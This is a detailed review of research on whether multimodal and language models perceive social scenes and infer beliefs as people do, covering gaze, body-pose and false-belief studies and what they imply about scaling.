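The film study compares generations of models. On stills, the correlation with people across all features combined rose from 0.71 with an early GPT-4 model to 0.79 with GPT-4.1. On clips it rose from 0.63 to 0.79, but some of that gain may come from extra frames. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Santavirta, Wu and Nummenmaa (2024) sent only two frames from clips shorter than ten seconds and four from longer ones, while the published version used eight.

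The gain on still images is easier to interpret because each model saw the same single picture. OpenAI's newer model was better at this task, but the result doesn't show whether size contributed, so it supports at most the wide reading of "scaling alone".

Garcia and colleagues found that image models with more parameters did not predict the ratings noticeably better than smaller ones. Across image, video and language models together, larger models had a slight advantage. The correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from 0.11 for whether people face each other to 0.35 for joint action, so size accounted for 1% to 12% of the variation in scores. Even this slight advantage is hard to interpret because the comparison mixes model types, and the language models had the benefit of human captions.

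Scale could still help despite this result. The models whose sizes the researchers plotted had at most about two billion parameters, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion. They also differed in architecture, training data and objective, and any of these differences could hide an effect of size. The result is evidence against the simpler idea that just making a familiar kind of image network several times larger will make it good at social judgement. A proper test would give the same clips and questions to multimodal models of several sizes from one family, all trained on the same data.

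### Later studies of whole scenes

Studies from 2026 cover newer models, though none exactly repeats either experiment. The Johns Hopkins result depended on human-written captions, but newer models can write good descriptions themselves. In *Social Caption* (2026), people scored models' descriptions of social scenes on six qualities, such as whether they covered the important people and interactions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25.9 out of 30, and its predecessor Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 23.4. Two generations of Alibaba's open model Qwen were further apart, at 18.9 and 23.5. People's scores are more trustworthy here than AI judges' scores, one of which was 29.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

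Smaller models still do poorly when they must follow a scene from moment to moment. *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on frames from three animated films, about one per second and without sound. The models rated how pleasant each moment was and how strongly it conveyed the characters' mental states. People had rated the same two qualities with a joystick while watching. The average correlation between the models' ratings and the human ratings was 0.43 for pleasantness and 0.27 for mental states, even after the researchers had shifted the human ratings in time to get the best match. On *Despicable Me*, which has a lot of dialogue, Google's Gemma 3 reached 0.64 for pleasantness and −0.05 for mental states. A single frame can show a smile, but what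 a character is thinking often depends on dialogue, which the models could not hear.

The three models also agreed more with one another than with people. If they make the same mistakes, averaging their ratings won't remove those mistakes, just as averaging five runs of one model wouldn't. Giving the models descriptions of earlier frames helped in some cases, but it sometimes led Gemma 3 to rate mental states as strong where people saw little. A follow-up, *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026), dropped Gemma 3. For each film, it predicted brain activity using whichever remaining model had best matched people's ratings of that film. Its brain results therefore don't show how well an arbitrarily chosen model would do.

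Some studies that resemble the film study tested how well models predict viewers' emotions, rather than how well they perceive the emotions of the people shown. The two can differ, as when an audience is frightened for a character who is cheerful because he hasn't seen the man behind the door. In *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels*, a thesis from the Turku group, Suominen (2026) had GPT-4.1 predict how strongly videos and images would make viewers feel 48 emotions and related states. The predictions closely matched the reports of 519 people. Romeo and Testolin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes*, also found good agreement on emotional reactions to images.

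Models do not always predict viewers' reactions well, either. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models the profiles of 673 participants and asked the models to rate how stimulating short videos were. Even Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the participants only to a limited extent, and the models' ratings were too low on average and too close to the middle of the scale. Predicting a particular person's response may be harder than predicting a group's average.

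These studies all compare models with human opinion, but in *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a question with a factual answer: had two people met before? They took 20-second clips from conversations between 96 pairs, half of them strangers. All the pairs played the same question game, so the topic didn't reveal which ones were strangers. The researchers tested 26 models, along with about 90 people for each format: transcripts, sound, and video with sound. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

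| | Average person | Majority vote of people | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Sound | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

The video experiment reproduces the 2025 disagreement, because the best model scored higher than the average person but lower than people's majority vote. Pooling about 30 people's answers to each clip raised human accuracy by 11 points, although no individual became more perceptive. With only 96 pairs, the difference between the best model and the majority vote could be due to chance. The researchers also chose the best model by its score on these same clips, which somewhat inflates its result. Only three models did reliably better than guessing.

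People did better with video than with sound alone, but the best models did not. Girard and colleagues conclude that the models make too little use of visible behaviour. The best video model was also biased towards answering "strangers". It correctly identified 92% of the strangers but only 42% of the pairs who knew each other, whereas the average person identified 63% and 59%. Once we allow for this bias, the model could tell the two groups apart about as well as the majority vote could. A developer might correct the bias by changing the threshold at which the model answers "strangers".

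## Gaze, body position and movement

Girard and colleagues concluded that models make too little use of visible behaviour. If so, models may be missing how people are positioned, where they are looking or how they move. Researchers have tested models on all three.

### Twelve numbers about two heads

In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) proposed that people judge interactions partly from the positions of bodies in three-dimensional space, and that most vision models do not represent these positions. They tested this on the same everyday clips as Garcia and colleagues.

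Qin and Isik used software called 4D Humans to estimate the positions of 45 points, mostly joints, on each person's body in every frame. The software tends to place children too far from the camera because it was trained mostly on adults, so they corrected the depth with a second program. They dropped 26 of the 250 clips because the software could not follow both people, and averaged the positions over the 90 frames of each remaining clip. This gave 270 numbers per clip, three coordinates for each of the 45 points on two people. As in the earlier study, they fitted a formula to predict ratings from these numbers, this time using 177 clips for fitting and 47 for testing.

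They then discarded most of the 270 numbers. For each person they kept three coordinates for head position and three numbers for the direction of the face, for a total of twelve numbers per clip. In the café, the twelve numbers would show that the woman's head is about a metre from the man's and that her face points toward the window. The numbers would not describe her expression, hands or eyes.

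The twelve numbers predicted the ratings about as well as all 270 did, and slightly better for whether people face each other and whether they act jointly. Removing depth lowered the correlation with human ratings by about 0.32 for the distance between people and 0.25 for communication, but by only 0.06 for facing.

Qin and Isik also compared the 270 joint-position numbers with the embeddings of 351 vision models. The joint positions predicted all five ratings better than the models did on average, by 0.25 for facing and 0.26 for joint action, but only the difference for facing was statistically reliable. The average also doesn't show how well the best models did, and one version of CLIP reached 0.78 for facing. A more useful test was to add the twelve numbers to each model's embedding and see whether the predictions improved.

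| What people rated | Models that improved, out of 351 | Average gain in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the space | 324 | 0.06 |
| Distance between people | 304 | 0.08 |
| Facing each other | 349 | 0.29 |
| Communicating | 322 | 0.15 |
| Acting jointly | 232 | 0.08 |

The gain for facing is large partly because the twelve numbers measure it almost directly. The gain for communication is more interesting, since none of the numbers measures whether anyone is talking or gesturing. The 351 results are not independent confirmations, because every model was tested on the same 47 clips.

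Manasi Malik and Isik showed in 2023 that a network can do well when it receives the geometry directly. Their SocialGNN classified short animations of two moving shapes as friendly, neutral or adversarial. It received the shapes' exact positions, speeds and distances from the program that made the animations, and treated the shapes as points joined by a relation. Garcia and Isik (2025) report in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* that SocialGNN was right 76% of the time, while a network that worked from the picture was right 48% of the time. Guessing would give 33%. The comparison favours SocialGNN because it did not have to find the shapes in the picture.

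### Where a person is looking

People can look in a different direction from the one their head faces. The woman in the café could face the window and still watch the man out of the corner of her eye. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell the difference. The researchers photographed a person at a table looking at one of two to four objects, then asked people and models which object it was. In a first round with 900 photographs, 59 people were right 89% of the time, while guessing would be right about 42% of the time. Of 111 multimodal models, 94 did not do reliably better than guessing.

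The researchers then tested five models on 1,360 new photographs. With four objects on the table, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, chose the right one 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People had scored 76% on similar photographs in the first round.

In some of the new photographs, the person kept his head still and moved only his eyes. GPT-5.2 was right 45% of the time when head and eyes pointed at the same object, but only 28% when they did not. When the photographs in a set differed only in the eyes, it gave the same answer for the whole set 58% of the time, compared with about 20% by chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models use head direction as a substitute for gaze. Blurry pictures can't be the main cause, because people solved most of the task at the same resolution and sharper pictures did not help GPT-5.2.

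They also found no relation between accuracy and size across 106 models with up to an estimated 100 billion parameters, and concluded that more parameters do not help. This is weaker evidence against scale than it seems, because nearly every model scored close to chance, leaving hardly any variation for size to explain, and the analysis left out the largest models. The instructions also asked for a letter without written reasoning, which could disadvantage a model that needs to work through the picture first.

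Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes on VLM*, did find an effect of size. They asked models to mark the point in a photograph where a person was looking, and measured the angle between the marked direction and the true one. For pairs of people, the models had to say whether the two were looking at each other (mutual gaze) or at the same thing (shared attention). The scores for pairs combine the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Half of the cases were true, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.67.

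| | Error in gaze direction | Mutual gaze | Shared attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTGS, a specialised gaze model | 11.0° | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on gaze | 14.2° | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4° | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT 5.4 | 22.4° | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 24.3° | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 29.9° | 0.80 | 0.63 |

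One person who completed the full set of photographs had an average error of 11.0°, the same as the specialised model. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters cut Qwen's error by 5.6°, but fine-tuning the smaller version on gaze cut it by 15.7°. The fine-tuned model located gaze more accurately than any of the larger models without this training. It kept the same architecture and still learned by predicting the next token, so its improvement counts as scaling on the wide reading but not the narrow one.

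More computation per answer also helped. When Wang and colleagues asked the small Qwen model to reason about the head, the eyes and the possible targets, and showed it two worked examples, its error fell from 48.5° to 30.7°. But the same prompt made it worse at judging mutual gaze and shared attention. The researchers suggest those judgements depend more on understanding the situation than on precise geometry.

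These photographs are easier than the ones of the table, because head direction and the activity in the scene often show where the person is looking. Gaze-LLE, another specialised model, came within about a degree of the human error on them, but was right only 47% of the time with four objects on Zhang and colleagues' table. Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore have achieved its error of 16.4° partly by using head direction. It would need to be tested on the table photographs to show that it can read eye direction.

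### Brief actions and moving dots

In video, a model must also notice when something happens. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) introduces about 14,000 questions on 1,208 clips of about 12 seconds, most of which show young children with adults. Annotators watched the clips without sound, so the answers depend on what is visible.

The largest Qwen3.5 model tested, with 27 billion parameters, outscored people on questions about setting, activity and age, 88.5% to 82.1%. It was also slightly better than people at identifying which object someone was attending to, perhaps because a child often looks at the toy in her hand. But on shared attention it scored 62.0%, while people scored 93.2%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also scored 62.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 60.7%, though neither is its developer's strongest model.

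The study tested shared attention in three sizes of model from each of three families. Qwen3.5 scored 56.0% with 4 billion parameters, 60.6% with 9 billion and 62.0% with 27 billion, a gain of about 7 points for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, it would need roughly 20,000 times more parameters to match people. InternVL3.5 improved much faster, from 29.2% with 4 billion parameters to 54.2% with 38 billion, and at its rate would need about 33 times more. Qwen3-VL did slightly worse with 32 billion parameters than with 8 billion. These estimates are too far apart to support a forecast, but increasing size has not reliably produced this skill in models of up to 38 billion parameters.

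Models did worse on short actions than on long ones. When asked what happened at a given moment, the typical model was right about 44% of the time if the action lasted less than a second, and about 60% if it lasted five seconds or more. Huynh and colleagues suggest that models see too few frames of a short action. This would seriously limit their ability to read people, because a glance often lasts less than a second.

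Point-light displays, like the one of the two dancers, isolate movement. People readily recognise actions in them, but *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) found that models consistently scored low. Newer models are better at recognising a body in a single frame of dots. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025), later versions of Gemini recognised a body in a pattern that an earlier version took for a constellation. However, turning the picture by 20 degrees disrupted every model shown, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are a few examples rather than a measured error rate, but a model that understands well how bodies are built should cope with a slight tilt.

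### Training on human judgements

If models do badly because their training rarely rewards them for noticing social cues, different training should help even if the models stay the same size. Garcia and Isik tested this with 49,484 judgements of which of three clips was the odd one out. Each judgement implies that the other two clips, *i* and *j*, are more like each other than either is like the odd one, *k*. With *d* for the distance between two clips' embeddings, the training penalty is

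max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2)

The penalty is zero when the odd clip is at least 0.2 further from *i* than *j* is. If the similar clips, *i* and *j*, are 0.5 apart and the odd one is 0.4 from *i*, the penalty is 0.3, and training changes the network to reduce it. A second penalty makes the overall pattern of distances among the clips more like the human pattern.

Garcia and Isik trained fewer than 2% of each network's parameters on judgements of 200 clips, and tested the networks on 50 others. One network was V-JEPA 2, a video model of LeCun's JEPA type with about 300 million parameters. Its embeddings explained 8.7% of the variation in people's similarity judgements before this training and 17.2% afterwards, against a noise ceiling of 21.3%. A smaller related network with 86 million parameters went from 5.8% to 16.5%, almost twice the larger network's score before training. Embeddings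 of human captions explained at most 13.4%.

The researchers also trained the smaller network to copy the similarities between captions instead of the similarities people reported. This version reached only 12.3%, so the network had learned something from human judgements that it could not learn from the captions.

The smaller network learned from clips of real people, but some of what it learned carried over to Malik and Isik's test with moving shapes. A simple classifier using the network's embeddings was right 81% of the time, up from 55%. People agree with one another about 83% of the time. SocialGNN scored 76%, and with only 100 test animations, the difference between it and the classifier could be due to chance. Unlike SocialGNN, though, the network worked from the images themselves.

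Garcia and Isik (2026) claim in a conference abstract, *Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning Makes Vision Models More Human-Like in Social Perception*, that human judgements can close the gap between vision models and people. This is nearly right for similarity judgements, but the fuller paper also reports that the smaller network's embeddings became slightly worse at predicting whether people were communicating. The judges were mostly students at one American university, so the network may also have learned some of their particular habits of comparison.

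Training on the right examples had mixed effects elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gaze-LLE on about 1,600 of their photographs. When the head and eyes pointed at different objects, its accuracy on new photographs rose from 16% to 34%, which is still poor. Every photograph shows one of the same three people, so the model may partly have learned what their eyes look like.

Huynh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 to describe interactions, using 485 clips of children. The 9-billion-parameter version mentioned 11% of the details in human descriptions before fine-tuning and 23% after, about the same as the 27-billion version without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did not improve the larger version. Huynh and colleagues think the training mainly taught the smaller model how to talk about nonverbal behaviour and did not fix its failures of perception.

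### Is the information really missing?

Qin and Isik's results suggest an argument that scaling alone cannot give vision models human-level social perception. People judge interactions from the positions and directions of bodies in three dimensions. Vision models lack this information, and a larger network cannot use information it does not have.

The argument works only if the models lack the information. The experiments show only that a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding does not recover it well. In the same test by Qin and Isik, the internal embeddings of 4D Humans predicted the ratings worse than the average vision model's embeddings did. Yet 4D Humans calculates body positions, except for the corrected depth, from those embeddings. A network can evidently contain much of the geometry even when this test does not detect it. Garcia and Isik likewise interpret their results as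 evidence that the networks already contained the social information and that training made it usable, although training may also have added some.

The clips do contain the information, since 4D Humans recovered it from them. 4D Humans is built on a transformer, so transformers can learn three-dimensional geometry with suitable training. A critic of scaling could reply that it also relies on a ready-made template of the human body, the kind of purpose-built part that scaling alone excludes. Some information is lost, though. For example, a model that receives one frame per second misses a half-second glance that falls between two frames. Developers can supply more frames, but that counts as scaling only on the wide reading.

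The argument also depends on people using these twelve numbers to make their ratings, which is uncertain because the numbers could predict the ratings without people using them. Qin and Isik expect that judging motives and intentions takes more than these simple cues, so a model that gets the geometry exactly right might still fail to understand why the woman turned away.

Even if the 351 models lack the geometry, larger ones may learn it. Most of the 351 were image networks far smaller than today's leading models, and none was a leading multimodal model that answers questions. Qwen's larger version and Gemini 3.1 Pro have lower gaze errors, as we would expect if models learn more geometry as they improve, though Google does not say how much of Gemini's advantage comes from size. Qin and Isik conclude only that more human-like machines may need explicit geometry as well as scale.

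The argument is more convincing when it is about training data. If head and eyes point at the same thing in 95% of training pictures, a model that always follows the head is right 95% of the time, and more pictures of the same kind will not change that percentage. Scaling could still help, because ten times as many pictures contain ten times as many exceptions and a larger network may learn rarer patterns, but only if the training text says where people are looking, which captions seldom do. *GRASP* (2026) describes large-scale training data that connects gaze and gesture with social reasoning as scarce, and provides 290,000 questions about 46,000 video clips to help fill the gap.

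A direct test would be to train several sizes of one model on the same data and add Qin and Isik's twelve numbers to each. If the numbers helped the largest model much less than the smallest, models would be learning the geometry through scale. If they helped every size equally, the critics would have a much stronger case against the narrow reading.

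## Inferring what other people believe

A model could follow every glance in the café and still miss that the man wrongly believes the argument is over. To notice this, an observer has to distinguish what is true from what the man believes. Researchers mostly test this ability with short written stories, which suit language models because the stories need no pictures.

### The false-belief test

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic false-belief test in 1983. A boy called Maxi helps put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is out, his mother moves it to a green one. Children are then asked where Maxi will look for it. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026), none of the children aged three to four correctly pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those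 aged six to nine.

They tested models on stories of the same type. In one, Ed comes home, puts his keys in the hall and leaves his bag in the study. Seana comes home a few minutes later. Ed goes to the bathroom and doesn't see Seana move the keys from the hall to the study. The story stops mid-sentence at "Ed thinks the keys are in the". The correct next word is "hall", although the keys are now in the study.

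The true-belief control is the same story except that Ed watches Seana move the keys before he goes to the bathroom, so the right word is now "study". Without this control, a model could score 100% by always naming the first hiding place. That model would get every control wrong, so including them would lower its average to 50%, no better than guessing.

Sean Trott and colleagues wrote these stories for a 2023 study of one version of GPT-3. There are 12 stories, each in 16 versions, for a total of 192 items. Ed either sees the move or doesn't, and the last sentence either says what he "thinks" or says that he "goes to get the keys from the". The versions also differ in which place the story mentions first and which it mentions last, so a model can't do well just by repeating the most recent one.

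### Early successes and small alterations

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind may have emerged by itself in language models as they grew, and that the best of them did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test it. Tomer Ullman replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He altered Kosinski's stories in ways that should not confuse anyone who understands beliefs. For example, when he made a container transparent, so that a character could see what was inside regardless of the label, the model got the answers wrong.

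In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story bit by bit to find out why models fail on it. Models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. A model that lacks this common sense about seeing could still reason correctly about what follows from what a person has seen.

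The models may also have memorised the tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that GPT-4's training data probably included the older ones. For *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues therefore wrote new stories to use alongside the published ones. They gave both sets to about 50 people and, in 15 separate sessions each, to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. People and models were close to perfect on both sets, so the models probably hadn't just memorised the wording. But the new stories kept the old plot, which a model could also have learned.

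Strachan and colleagues also gave 757 people stories with Ullman-style alterations. The GPT models did badly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. This weakens his objection, because if failing an altered story shows that a model has no theory of mind, it shows the same about many adults. People and models may still fail for different reasons, and the researchers could not tell whether either group followed the familiar script or did not take transparency into account.

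Their results on social blunders show that a score can mislead without a control. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people because it usually replied that the story didn't say. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, it was right every time. LLaMA2 beat people on the original question. But when the researchers rewrote the stories to suggest that the speaker did know, its answers were much the same as when the stories gave no hint either way. It had scored well because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, which was always correct in the original stories.

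Results also depend on how researchers score cautious answers. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, used answers collected in November 2023 and gave marks for several questions about each blunder. GPT-4 came close to human accuracy, though up to 42% of its answers contained a hedge such as "maybe". Older models could also handle nested beliefs ("I think that you believe that she knows"). Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, found that GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on questions with six levels of nesting.

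### Size and the word "thinks"

We don't know GPT-4's size, so we can't tell from these results how much size contributed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. For each of the 192 items, they counted as the model's answer whichever of the two places it gave the higher probability of being the next word. Some of the models' developers publish their training data, and the researchers found none of the test items when they searched it.

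Larger models did better overall. Each additional billion parameters raised the log-odds of a correct answer (the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by about 0.05. At that rate, ten billion more parameters would raise a model's log-odds from 0 to 0.5, and its score from 50% to about 62%.

We can't use this figure to predict how well much larger models will do. It implies that another hundred billion parameters would take a model from 50% to over 99%, but the largest models in the study had 70 billion. The formula also assumes that every additional billion parameters helps equally. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same 192 items to 41 open models and instead estimated the gain from each tenfold increase in size, at about 8 percentage points. The two formulas give broadly similar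 gains for a model that grows from 1 billion to 11 billion parameters. For one that grows from 100 billion to 110 billion, Trott and colleagues' formula gives a gain of a third of a percentage point, while the other still adds 0.5 to the log-odds.

Trott and colleagues also had answers from 613 people, who had each completed one story. People were right about 83% of the time, the best model 74.5% and the average model 56.4%. Only 14 of the 41 models reliably changed their answers depending on whether the character had seen the move. Size was the only property that reliably predicted a model's score, but the best model, with 13 billion parameters, beat a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family.

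Larger models did better overall and on false-belief stories, but worse on true-belief stories. The following scores are for OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They come from near the end of pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | Average |
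|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% | 57% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% | 73% |

With "thinks", the 13-billion version got 94% of the false-belief stories right but only 19% of the controls. It answered "hall" 94% of the time when Ed had not seen the move and 81% of the time when he had. The false-belief score alone therefore doesn't show that the model understood Ed's mistake, because it usually answered as if he were mistaken even when he wasn't.

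However, the larger models' answers still depended on what Ed saw. We can measure this by taking how often a model answers "hall" when Ed missed the move and subtracting how often it does so when he watched. A model whose answers didn't depend on what he saw would score zero. Averaged over the two wordings, the difference is 3 points for the smallest version and 15, 28 and 46 for the successively larger ones. People's 83% corresponds to a difference of about 65 points. Size therefore seems to have helped, at least on these stories, although the models also developed a strong tilt towards "hall" after the word "thinks" as they grew. Comparing these OLMo 2 versions comes closer than most comparisons to testing scaling alone in the narrow sense, because they belong to one family and had not yet had any post-training.

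Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace this bias to how people use the word "thinks." Saying "the man thinks the argument is over" hints that it isn't, whereas saying he "knows" it is over does not. Writers often use "thinks" when someone's belief differs from the facts, so a model trained to predict text can learn to associate the word with false beliefs. This association makes the model more accurate when Ed is mistaken but less accurate when he is right.

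People have this bias too. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" also made people more likely to name the old hiding place, by almost exactly as much as in the median model. Adults also found the true-belief stories somewhat harder, though the gap was far smaller than in the models. So the bias alone isn't evidence that models lack theory of mind. But people still usually noticed when Ed had seen the move, and no model was as sensitive to this as they were.

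### How the bias develops

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 50 saved versions of each OLMo 2 model from different points in pre-training to see when the bias appears. They counted a story as correct only if the model answered correctly with both wordings. The gap between scores on true and false beliefs widened during pre-training, so the bias came from learning to predict text, before developers had trained the models to follow instructions.

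The 7-billion-parameter version scored over 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but it took at least 300 billion to score consistently above chance on the belief stories, and its scores on them kept fluctuating after that. Training on more of the same text does not appear to improve the ability to infer beliefs as steadily as it lowers prediction error.

Post-training on instructions made models somewhat better at false-belief stories that didn't contain the word "thinks". Post-training them to reason raised their scores overall but made them even more dependent on the wording. This result may understate reasoning models' ability, because the researchers recorded only the probability of the next word, so the models couldn't write out their reasoning first.

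The researchers then tried to change the bias directly in an instruction-trained version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. They took pairs of stories that differed only in whether the last sentence used "thinks", recorded the numbers inside the network at the last token of each, and subtracted one set from the other. They call the result a think vector. They then added this vector to the network's internal numbers, or subtracted it, while the model completed a story they had not used to make the vector.

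In the layers where this worked best, adding the vector to stories without "thinks" improved the model's answers about false beliefs and worsened its answers about true ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effects. Subtracting it also improved the answers for true-belief stories with "thinks". However, adding the vector to false-belief stories that already contained "thinks" made the answers slightly worse, perhaps because it was redundant there. The experiment is good evidence that the wording causes part of the model's behaviour, though it covers only one model and two ways of ending the sentence.

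### Models that reason before they answer

Most leading models now write out some reasoning before they answer, which should make them less dependent on a single word. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four such models from 2025 (Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini), as well as Claude with its reasoning switched off. All of them got every ordinary false-belief story right, and only Grok made mistakes on stories about what one character thinks another believes.

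The researchers then wrote eight new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because his originals could have been in the newer models' training data. They report scores for seven of them, with two questions each, for a maximum of 14 marks. Claude got 10 marks with reasoning and 7 without, GPT-5 got 9.5, and the other two got 9 each.

In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes a label on it and reads "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had put the toys there himself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the models already had most of the ability they needed and that reasoning helped them use it more reliably. Jake's story fits this conclusion well, but one comparison on 14 questions is little evidence for a general claim.

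The models lost most of their marks on two stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and while he is at school Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. The intended answer is that when Adu comes back into the room, he will look on the suitcase, because he can see the flower there. Claude's reasoning described the story as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest. In the other, the flower is put in a transparent bag and then in an aquarium, and only GPT-5 got any marks on that story.

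Claude seems to have recognised a familiar plot and overlooked the details. But in the story Adu also doesn't know what happened while he was away, and the question is where he "thinks" the flower is, so a careful reader could reasonably answer for the moment before he looks around. De Haan and colleagues did not test people on these stories, and we can't assume that people would have passed, since they failed half of Strachan and colleagues' alterations. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the two stories are hard because they require picturing the room.

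Their paper also includes results from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's earlier reasoning models on reworded false-belief stories. Some of the models had adjustable reasoning effort.

| Model and reasoning effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
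| o3-mini, medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, medium | 96.0% | 45.5% | 70.8% |
| o1, high | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 62.5% to nearly 100% on false-belief stories but fell by as much on true-belief stories, so its average didn't change. It had become more inclined to expect a mistake without getting better at telling who was mistaken. The larger o1 did improve with more reasoning, almost entirely on true-belief stories. It still got about half of those wrong, which is surprising because it almost never failed when the character was mistaken. The paper gives no human scores on the same stories, so some of those errors could come from confusing items.

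### Playing against an opponent

A player in a game has to infer what an opponent expects and use that inference, which is closer to what people do in conversation than reporting what a character in a story believes. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 251 people play two games against computer opponents and ran models through the same games 2,099 times.

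In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it doesn't. Players faced the employer for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect, so to do well, players had to consider how their past choices would affect its next one.

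With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 earned 18.5 points per round, DeepSeek's model 18.0 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 14.2. When the researchers asked the models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, their scores rose to 27.8, 25.1 and 22.4. GPT-5 earned 26.6 without this step. People's average score was between GPT-5's 26.6 and GPT-4.1's 27.8, and did not differ reliably from either.

Higher earnings do not prove that a model understood its opponent. When asked to predict first, GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek's model did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, but both still earned far more than before. Groups that changed their choices more often also tended to earn more, so part of the gain may have come from playing less predictably.

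The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves labelled by neutral letters when models played. Each player faced three opponents for 40 rounds each. The opponents ranged from a simple one to one that reasoned about what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 adjusted its play to each opponent and did better than people. But people had at most three seconds to choose, while GPT-5 could reason before each choice and read the earlier rounds as text. This is strong evidence that a 2025 model can adapt to an opponent's strategy, but weaker evidence that it does so better than a person would with the same time and a record of earlier rounds.

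### Three readings of a pass

Suppose a model says Ed will look in the hall. It could have learned that stories of this kind usually end with someone looking in the wrong place. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Kosinski, recommends testing for simpler explanations, such as learned associations, as researchers do with animals. The model could also be partly competent, able to keep track of what Ed saw but easily thrown off by a word or a transparent bag. Or it could really infer what Ed believes and use that to predict what he will do.

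These readings predict different things about larger models:

- If models have only learned a pattern, larger ones should follow it more closely. False-belief scores should rise, true-belief scores should stay low or fall, and stories that break the pattern should defeat models of every size.
- If models are partly competent, larger ones should depend more on what the character saw, but particular errors should disappear at different rates. Hints and extra reasoning should often help.
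- If models really infer beliefs, scores on true and false beliefs should rise together, and small changes should trouble larger models no more than they trouble people.

The pattern-matching interpretation explains why OLMo 2's scores on true-belief stories with "thinks" fell as the models grew, why o3-mini's average stayed the same, and why Claude mistook the flower on the suitcase for the classic test. It less easily explains OLMo 2's growing sensitivity to what Ed saw. A defender could reply that the pattern may simply include the words "doesn't see", since the stories use them to describe Ed missing the move.

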